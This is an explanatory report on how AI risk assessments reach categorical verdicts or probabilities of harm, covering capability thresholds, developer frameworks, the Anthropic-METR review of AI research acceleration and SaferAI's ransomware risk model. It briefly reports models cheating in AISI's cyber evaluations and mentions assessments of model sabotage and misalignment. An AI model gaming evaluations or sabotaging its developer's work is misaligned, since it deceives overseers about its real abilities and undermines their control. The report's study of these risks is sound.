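# Qualitative verdicts or numeric probabilities in AI risk assessments for policymakers

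## What an AI risk assessment tells a policymaker

A dangerous-capability assessment studies whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Assessors test the system, compare its results with those of earlier systems or human experts, and write a conclusion for the people who must decide how to respond. That conclusion can be a categorical verdict, chosen from a short list such as "not reached", "cannot be ruled out" or "reached". It can also be a numeric probability, which is a degree of belief, between 0 and 100%, that a defined event will happen by a defined date. The two usually concern different things, so a policymaker who treats them as interchangeable can misinterpret either.

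### Who writes assessments, who reads them and what they decide

Companies, independent evaluators and governments all write AI risk assessments. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues for combining all three kinds, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. It also argues that governments should be required to test the most advanced models before release.

The law increasingly requires AI developers to assess their models' risks. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency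 Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of such models. The law doesn't specify whether a result should be a category or a number, but it requires each company to describe its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, and comparing a model with a threshold naturally produces a verdict. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the division of labour behind the law, in which companies assess and disclose risks and public bodies check the disclosures. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

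The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* is meant for governments, industry and the public. Its American counterpart was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center works through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reported that it had completed more than 40 assessments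 by then, including some of unreleased models whose developers had lowered the safeguards for testing.

The first people to read a company's risk assessment are usually its own managers, who have to decide whether to release the model. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) commit to stating in advance what level of risk they will accept and to using it to decide whether to keep developing, selling or using a model. Regulators read the assessment next. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent out its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's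 first requests for information*).

In the United States, one official verdict already has a fixed consequence. Under the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers who join the voluntary scheme then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out reading the scheme as a licensing requirement.

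Legislators have the slower decision of whether to write new rules at all. Singer and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because acting too early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed to harm. For this decision, how soon harm might come and how bad it might be matter at least as much as any single test result.

Some of these readers never see the conclusions. In June 2026 administration officials told the US centre to pause its public reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd asked for the reports to resume in a press release at the end of that month, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). A joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3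 came out in July. The US government's framework for testing, finished in August, was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Tripwires, and one invented example

Much of AI risk assessment relies on the idea of a tripwire. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) starts from what he calls if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model ever has a certain ability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. The ability named in the promise is the tripwire, or capability threshold. Karnofsky proposes, as one candidate, the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. A framework may add an early-warning threshold, a lower level of ability that leaves time to prepare.

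Karnofsky wants a tripwire to describe an ability that might appear fairly soon and could plausibly lead to serious harm, with very high potential damage. The protections should be hard to put in place, since a company can adopt easy ones at once. The description should be precise enough to guide the design of the hardest practical test for the ability. Governments can use the same structure. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) matches hazardous capabilities of biological AI tools to policy responses.

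A tripwire is an ability, and assessors can only observe test results, so in practice they pick a test and a cut-off score to stand in for it. Suppose, then, that a developer has a biology test with a threshold of 70. At 70 it will treat a model as able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and will strengthen its safeguards before release. Its new model scores 62. The predecessor scored 45. An assessor could write up the result in either of two ways:

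> The model has moved toward the capability threshold for biology but has not tripped it.

> There is a 2% chance that, by 31 December 2027, someone using this model will cause a biological incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

The 2% and the scores are both invented. The casualty figure comes from the California law, which counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

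### Capability, likelihood and evidence

The verdict describes what the model can do or, more narrowly, how its score on one test compares with a chosen threshold. How much that ability matters depends on who is using it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains this with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, such as expertise, money, materials and laboratories, and AI adds rungs to it. A model that scores 62 may help a novice without a laboratory very little but be of great help to a trained team stuck on one step.

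The probability of harm depends on more than the model. It also depends on how many people would try, whether the safeguards hold, and whether a supplier refuses to sell them DNA. Results from biology show that people's ability on paper can far exceed their results in the laboratory. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% in the other group.) In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, though, researchers found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage task. There may still be an effect that the trial could not distinguish from chance, and its models dated from mid-2025. Even so, the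 protocol study alone cannot give a probability of harm, because it did not test whether people could do the laboratory work, which is harder.

Official definitions tend to be exact about the size of a harm and vague about its likelihood, so readers have to guess how probable a disaster must be before it counts. The California law sets thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Karnofsky looks for a "nontrivial likelihood" of damage above $100 billion or a "substantial likelihood" of damage above $10 billion.

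Verdicts and probabilities both also depend on the quality of the evidence. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can push a score above the model's real ability. It has also found that raising the limit on an AI agent's computing during a test changes the measured ability, so a low limit can hide what a better-funded user would get. The 62 could therefore be too high or too low, and it is only eight points below the threshold. Even a good test can't establish the risk if it tests for the wrong danger. "Capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them," Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, told Cybersecurity Dive.

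### Why neither sentence translates into the other

A reader has to add assumptions to get from "not tripped" to a probability. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), arguments for a system's safety often assume that a model that does not show a capability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it. This holds only if the test covers the skills that matter, the assessors got the model's best performance, and users will not later do better with extra tools or training. Even then, calculating a probability requires estimates of how many people will attempt an attack, how many of them will use this model, how much it will improve their chances, and how often something else will stop them. Two assessors could agree entirely about the 62 and arrive at 0.1% and 5% because one thinks there are many more would-be attackers.

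It is just as hard to infer a model's score from its probability of harm. A model that scores 80 but is open only to vetted laboratories might carry the same 2% risk as a model that scores 55 and that anyone can download and alter. To act on the 2%, a policymaker also needs a risk threshold, which is a stated limit on the probability and size of harm, whereas the developer in the example has already decided what happens when a model scores 70.

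The probability also doesn't show how much of the risk is due to the model. If the same people had a 1.5% chance of carrying out such an attack without the model, the model would have added half a percentage point. CSIS argues that evaluations should measure this added risk relative to the tools an actor already has. An assessor can report it by stating the probability as an increase over the risk without the model.

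The word "moved" in the verdict describes a trend, which the 2% omits. The score rose 17 points in one generation, and another rise of that size would put the next model at 79. The 2% covers only the present model, but a government has good reason to care about the next one when deciding whether to pay for stronger screening of DNA orders.

### What "2%" and "low confidence" mean

The probability of a single event, such as an attack in 2027, is a degree of belief, because nobody can repeat the year many times and count the attacks. An assessor who gives a probability of 2% considers the event about as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag of 2 red balls and 98 white ones. Another assessor with different information can reasonably give a different figure.

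An assessor's probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that over many forecasts, events given a 20% chance occur about 20% of the time. Forecasting tournaments measure calibration, along with other qualities, using the Brier score. Calibration can only be judged over a whole record of forecasts, and the record has to be long when the probabilities are small. If an assessor correctly gave 2% to each of 100 unrelated events, there would still be about a 13% chance that none of them happened. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster may not help a policymaker decide which case to worry about, because a forecaster can achieve perfect calibration by giving the long-run average for every case.

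Confidence describes how good the evidence behind a judgment is. US intelligence analysts rate it high, moderate or low. They state the likelihood of the event separately, and their agencies have official scales that tie words such as "unlikely" to ranges of numbers. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and one can hold that figure with high confidence. In a tennis match between two players one knows nothing about, 50% is also a sensible estimate of either player's chance of winning, but confidence in it is low, and a few minutes of watching them warm up might change it to 80%. Low confidence therefore means that the estimate could easily change. Analysts have often expressed low confidence by lowering the estimate itself, which is a mistake. In the biology example, an assessor who cut 2% to 0.5% because the tests were weak would be treating a lack of evidence as evidence that the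 risk is lower.

Verdicts also need a label describing the testing behind them. A verdict of "not tripped" should carry much less weight after a week of testing with limited computing power than after specialists have spent months trying to get the model to perform as well as it could.

### Accountability, misreading and manipulation

One test for comparing the formats is accountability, meaning whether anyone can later show that the assessor was wrong. Other people can rerun the biology test and check that the score is 62, but that would not show whether 70 was a sensible threshold. A probability does commit the assessor to a claim about the outcome, but if the event does not happen in 2027, that would be compatible with 2%, 0.02% and 20%. The California law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable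 and made in good faith. An assessor using either format could probably rely on that exemption. An assessment can also be specific without numbers. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* offers nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur, which is a separate question from how likely it is.

Policymakers can misread both verdicts and probabilities. They may take "not tripped" to mean "safe", especially if a summary leaves out the word "moved". They may dismiss a 2% probability as negligible, or mistake it for a measured rate, like those in road accident statistics, when it is a judgment about something that has not happened.

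Manipulation occurs when someone with a stake in the conclusion changes it without any change in the evidence. A developer who has seen the result of 62 could raise the threshold to 80. One who prefers probabilities could lower the percentage by choosing an earlier date or counting only incidents with more than 5,000 victims. Separating the people who set the standard from the people who apply it helps prevent this. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the American executive order, under which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors.

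Government assessors can have interests of their own. According to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, officials recently asked staff at the US testing centre to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. The centre's official duties, as NIST lists them, already include both evaluating American AI systems and guarding them against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

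## How test results become a categorical verdict

A developer makes several choices before it can call a threshold "reached" or "not reached". It defines the threshold in words, picks tests as proxies for it, and decides how far below the threshold a result should trigger a warning. Then it runs the tests, judges what the results mean and chooses a category. Two developers who made these choices differently could reach different verdicts on the same model.

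### From words to a score

A threshold usually starts as a sentence or two. For example, OpenAI's threshold for a "High" capability in biology is the ability to give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with basic relevant training, and "counterfactual" means compared with what that person could do using the tools of 2021. The definition has no number for how much assistance is meaningful.

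*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares the policies of twelve developers. Nine define capability thresholds. Microsoft keeps its thresholds qualitative so that it can apply them flexibly while people are still learning how to assess these risks. xAI and Magic rely far more on benchmark scores, which are easier for outsiders to check but harder to connect to a particular harm.

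Assessors can't ask novices to build a real weapon, so they test some of the abilities a model would need to help them do it. Anthropic ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, tested whether it could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Tests like these are mostly easier than the real task, so failure is more informative than success. A model that can't find the mistakes in a laboratory protocol probably can't guide a novice through the whole process, but a model that finds them all may not be able to either.

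Assessors also need a safety margin, because models improve between rounds of tests. An early version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", a gap measured by how much developers scale up a model, so that testers would have warning before a model became dangerous. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It could not predict the gap with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The longer interval requires a wider margin, because a model can improve more in that time.

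Assessors have to get the model's best performance in tests. Anthropic found that some of its early tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of greatly underestimating capabilities was low. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared commit developers to drawing out a model's full capabilities.

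### How much doubt a score leaves

The invented biology test from the previous section has a threshold of 70, and the new model scored 62. Suppose the test has a standard error of 5 points. If the developer repeated it many times with fresh questions, about two-thirds of the scores would fall within 5 points of the model's true ability. Suppose also that the assessor has a flat prior, which means that before the test every level of ability seemed equally likely. The assessor's belief about the true ability then follows a bell curve centred on the score, with a standard deviation of 5:

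P(true ability above 70) = 1 − Φ((70 − score) / 5)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A score of 62 is 1.6 standard errors below the threshold, so the chance that the true ability is above 70 is about 5%. A score of 69 is 0.2 standard errors below, so the chance is about 42%.

| Score | Chance that true ability is above 70 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 62 | 5% | Not reached |
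| 66 | 21% | Not reached |
| 69 | 42% | Not reached |
| 70 | 50% | Reached |
| 74 | 79% | Reached |

As the score rises from 62 to 69, the probability that the model is past the threshold rises nearly eightfold, but the verdict stays the same. The verdict changes at 70, where the probability is only eight percentage points higher than at 69. A policymaker who sees only "not reached" cannot distinguish a model that is probably well short of the threshold from one that has nearly even odds of being past it.

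An early-warning threshold helps with this. If the developer wants a warning whenever the chance that the model's true ability has reached 70 is above 5%, it has to put the warning threshold 1.64 standard errors below 70, at about 61.8. The score of 62 would just trigger it. This also produces more false alarms. A model whose true ability was 62, 8 points below 70, would trigger the warning about half the time.

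The 42% also depends on the flat prior. An assessor who had expected the model's ability to be about 60, with a standard deviation of 5 points, would combine that expectation with the score of 69 to get an estimate of 64.5, with only a 6% chance that the ability is above 70. The standard error covers only chance variation, not errors that push every score in the same direction, such as the cheating and tight computing limits that AISI has found in its own tests. So even a careful calculation like this probably makes the score look more precise than it is.

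### The categories developers use

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has the most explicit category between "no" and "yes". Its yellow line is an early warning, and its red line marks what the lab considers intolerable. Models below the yellow line are in a green zone and suitable for routine release with monitoring. Models between the two lines are in a yellow zone and need stronger safeguards and controlled release. The lab calls for development or release to stop for models in the red zone. It tested 18 models from several companies and put none in the red zone. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but most did for persuasion and manipulation.

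Google DeepMind's main categories are its critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google added "tracked" tiers below its critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both tracked and critical levels for those weapons and for loss of control, but only against critical levels for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google has also used alert thresholds, which are test results that suggest a model may soon reach a critical level. In 2025 it announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical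 level.

The version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical one opens up a new kind of route. There is no official category just below High. Under its previous framework, OpenAI rated its o1-preview model "medium" in biology, and it later described a version of its deep research system as "on the cusp" of helping novices meaningfully. When a model may have reached High, OpenAI can treat it as if it had. It did so for biology in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition.

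In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore also published an assessment of whether the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

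"Cannot rule out" describes how much the assessor knows, whereas a middle level such as yellow describes how capable the model is. Shanghai AI Lab used both when it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. It added that it would need more detailed study before making any further claims. A policymaker who reads this as "the models are yellow" would overstate the finding. Strengthening safeguards is the sensible response to a model that is definitely yellow, but if the model only might be yellow, better tests could be more useful, provided there is time to run them.

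| Developer | Official levels | Category between "no" and "yes" | What a higher level leads to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Yellow and red lines | Yellow zone | Stronger safeguards and controlled release at yellow; suspension at red |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked and critical levels | Tracked level, for some dangers | Mitigations at the critical level |
| OpenAI | High and Critical | None, but it may treat a model as High as a precaution | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
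| Anthropic | One threshold for each of several dangers | "Cannot rule out", used informally | Protections that differ by danger |
| Microsoft | Low, medium, high, critical | Medium | Decisions about mitigations and release |

The same word can mean different things at different companies. At Microsoft, a "medium" model in biology gives some help to a person with a PhD in a related field. A "high" one gives a meaningful boost either to such an expert working on a new threat or to someone with an ordinary science education working on a known one. OpenAI's "High" covers only novices and known threats. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must define at least one tier that their model has not reached, so every signatory will have a tier to report as "not reached", however capable its model is.

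### What saturated tests do to a verdict

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them. Saturation weakens a verdict of "not reached", because assessors base that verdict on models failing tests that are mostly easier than the real task. Once a model passes them all, that evidence is gone, but passing easier tests is only weak evidence that the model can do the real task. The assessor can then conclude only "cannot rule out" until someone builds a harder test.

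The AI researcher Hjalmar Wijk pointed out in a November 2025 post, which wunan shared on LessWrong, that Anthropic had described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation. In the same document, Anthropic reported that the median estimate among heavy users of its new model, Opus 4.5, was that it had doubled their output. Wijk suspected that these estimates were too high, but thought Anthropic had given very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI research.

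METR's own tests ran into similar trouble in 2026. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete about half the time. According to The Decoder, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to score above 16 hours, where METR has too few tasks for a precise estimate. METR could still have recognised a much more capable model. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

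When tests can't settle a question, assessors turn to softer evidence. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed its staff about how they used the model. In its first review of that report, METR (2026) found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

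### A low risk and a threshold that may have been crossed

Anthropic's threshold for AI research no longer relies mainly on tests of individual tasks. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, its models meet the threshold if they become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. They also meet it if Anthropic sees or expects a "dramatic acceleration", which it defines as a doubling of the rate of AI progress, provided that automation has plausibly caused a substantial part of it.

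Doubling means making two years of progress, at the baseline rate, in one year. If researchers normally achieve the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, counting both bigger computers and better algorithms, doubling means an 81-fold increase in one year, because two normal years would give 9 × 9. The baseline is the faster of two rates: the rate Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it had observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Having twice as many productive researchers would not necessarily meet this definition, because twice the work may not produce twice the progress.

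Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assessed its models up to 15 July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts the report's public conclusion that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Anthropic let METR read a private version, which was less definite. In it, Anthropic thought its central estimate of just below two was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

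In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It suggested that readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing and the use of AI. METR took no payment. In the accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stressed that much of the evidence had several plausible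 interpretations, and it could publish less than half of what it had found most informative.

The published evidence is mainly an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

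These numbers put Anthropic close to the position of the invented model that scored 69. Treating the confidence interval as a rough probability distribution centred on 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that the true multiple is above 2. This leaves out the doubt about which analysis is right, and it includes models newer than the ones in Anthropic's verdict. The multiple would also be too low if AI was already speeding up research before October 2025, because the comparison period would then be too fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would satisfy the second part of the definition. It was very unsure of this figure too, and thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

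People reached different verdicts on this evidence. Anthropic's was "not yet" and METR's was "plausible". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Most of the disagreement is about whether a figure that nobody can measure to within 0.1 is above or below 2. Reporting the figure as "1.9, and possibly above 2" would have avoided much of this disagreement.

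METR's two conclusions can both be true because the threshold concerns the speed of research, while the risk concerns whether the models will cause a catastrophe. A company can develop AI twice as fast as before while its current models still lack the ability or the opportunity to do catastrophic harm. Crossing the threshold matters because of what may come next, and Anthropic's definition reflects this by including whether the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

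A policymaker who reads only "low risk" may not realize that the time to prepare for much more capable models may be shrinking, and one who reads only "threshold crossed" may think the present models are about to cause a disaster. A rating also doesn't show how confident the assessor is in it. When Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported, readers could easily see the change. Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research "low", but that rating didn't show that Anthropic had become less confident in it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's implications for cybersecurity, says Anthropic's confidence fell because its best task-based tests had saturated.

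### What verdicts have in their favour

Despite these problems, a verdict is easier to produce than a probability of harm. To compare a score of 62 with a threshold of 70, an assessor needs only the test and some idea of its errors. The assessor doesn't have to estimate attackers and failed attacks, as a probability would require, so two assessors who disagree completely about terrorism can still agree that the model is below the threshold.

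A verdict can also trigger a response that people agreed on before they knew which model would be affected or how much a delay would cost. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy matched levels of capability with required protections, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. OpenAI promises not to release a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Of the twelve developers that METR compared, nine had set conditions for stopping a release and eight for stopping development. A probability of 2% can trigger such a response only if a risk threshold has also been set.

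However, a developer can later weaken the commitments it attached to a threshold. Anthropic's current policy separates the measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to alone. For the AI research threshold, its own plans include recording all critical development work, using AI to check the records for threats, and publishing risk reports that at least one independent expert reviews. These measures are milder than the pause Anthropic originally promised.

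A verdict also depends on assumptions about the wider world. Whoever set the danger threshold at 70 must have had some idea of who might use the model, what they could already do without it and what was stopping them. Developers base their thresholds on threat models, which are plausible routes from an AI system to severe harm. An assessor who compares a model's score of 62 with that threshold relies on the same assumptions, usually without having to write down how likely any of the routes is.

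## How assessors arrive at a probability of harm

Assessors usually work out a probability of harm with a risk model, which is a chain of steps from an AI capability to a harm. They pick a scenario, split it into steps small enough to estimate, find a probability or rate for each step from tests, past incidents or experts, and multiply these figures.

### A chain that leads to 2%

The assessor in the invented biology example could have reached the 2% chance of a serious incident by the end of 2027 as follows, again with invented numbers:

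| Step | Best estimate | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People or groups who seriously attempt such an attack | 40 | 40 attempts |
| Share who use this model | 25% | 10 attempts |
| Share of those who get past its safeguards | 20% | 2 attempts |
| Share of those who then succeed | 1% | 0.02 attacks |

The last figure is an expected number of attacks. If attacks happen independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.02), or 1.98%. The two figures are nearly equal only because attacks are rare. If the expected number were 2, the chance of at least one attack would be 86%.

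Two assessors who arrive at different probabilities can compare their chains line by line to find where they disagree. They can also use a chain to estimate how much a safeguard reduces the risk. For example, if half as many people got past the safeguards, the risk would fall to about 1%.

The assessor then has to work out how uncertainty in the four estimates affects the final probability. Suppose they are 90% sure that each estimate is within a factor of three of the truth. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the combined range is a factor of 3^√4, or nine, in either direction. The chance of an attack could then be anywhere from 0.2% to 16%. If all the errors point the same way, perhaps because the assessor is pessimistic about everything, the factor is 3^4, or 81, and the range is 0.02% to 80%.

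Even the central figure depends on how the assessor handles uncertainty in the estimates. Multiplying the best estimates gives 2%, but averaging over the whole range gives about 4% if the errors are independent. The average is higher because a true value nine times the estimate raises it by much more than a true value one-ninth of the estimate lowers it. An assessor who has to give a single probability should give the average. A policymaker who sees only "2%" can't tell whether it is the average or the product of the best estimates.

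### SaferAI's model of a ransomware gang

The most detailed public attempt to do this for AI comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in six steps. Assessors choose scenarios, build a chain for each, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose tests that indicate what an AI system can do, ask experts how each link would change at different levels of performance on those tests, and combine the answers by simulation.

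A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to cybercrime and espionage. Combining the types of attacker, target and attack from existing lists gives 560 combinations. SaferAI cut these to nine after removing the implausible ones and those where it expected AI to make little difference. The nine range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

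How finely to split a scenario into steps is partly a matter of taste. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but they require more estimates. Experts who estimate a broad step, such as whether a state's hackers will get into a network, can draw on what they know about how often it happens by any route. A detailed chain of small steps will leave some routes out.

SaferAI has published one of the nine models in full. It concerns criminal groups of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. These are its estimates for a world without useful AI:

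| Factor | Best estimate | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 | About 700 gangs and individuals who use ransomware services, narrowed down by size, target and method |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | A compromise between estimates of 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Nine uncertain steps, multiplied |
| Cost of a successful attack | $0.8 million | About $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for the average ransom, counting victims who don't pay |

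The nine steps include getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%), gaining an administrator's powers (70%) and moving to other machines (65%). The whole product is:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

The expected loss is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

Some of these inputs are solid, but others are little more than informed guesses. SaferAI thought there could be anywhere from 1 to 40 groups. It estimated 350 attempts by working backwards from the number of successful attacks, assuming that about 10% of attempts succeed. If it had used its own success rate of 6.4%, it would have got about 550. As a check, it calculated that its estimates implied ransom income of about $2.1 million per group, and found this plausible given that victims worldwide paid $813 million in 2024.

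SaferAI also had an outside expert review each model. To test whether reviewers would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and a reviewer who starts from a finished model may still stay too close to its numbers.

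The probabilities of the steps can be multiplied even though the steps depend on one another, because the experts estimate each one assuming that the attacker has succeeded at the step before. SaferAI stores the result as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that feed into it. Its simplified networks run only from test results to losses, but a fuller network can also run from an incident back to its likely cause. In an invented example, 30% of phishing campaigns use AI, and 8% of those succeed, compared with 4% of the others. Overall, 5.2% of campaigns succeed, and the chance that a successful one used AI is 0.024 / 0.052, or 46%. If investigators found AI behind 70% of successful campaigns, the assessor would have to raise the estimate of how many campaigns use AI or of how much it helps them. Assessors could use incident reports to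 correct a risk model in this way if there were enough of them.

### What the experts added

To estimate the effect of AI, SaferAI used two sets of hacking tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. SaferAI picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. It then asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest one an AI system could reliably do, and to estimate each factor in the chain if the criminals had that system.

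Of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited to join the study, nine agreed to take part. For the ransomware model alone, each had to supply 50 sets of estimates. Each set consisted of a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and gave a second round of estimates. This is a version of the Delphi method, which is meant to let experts learn from one another without the group following its most forceful member.

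The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 100%. One expert's figure with AI was a third of the baseline figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

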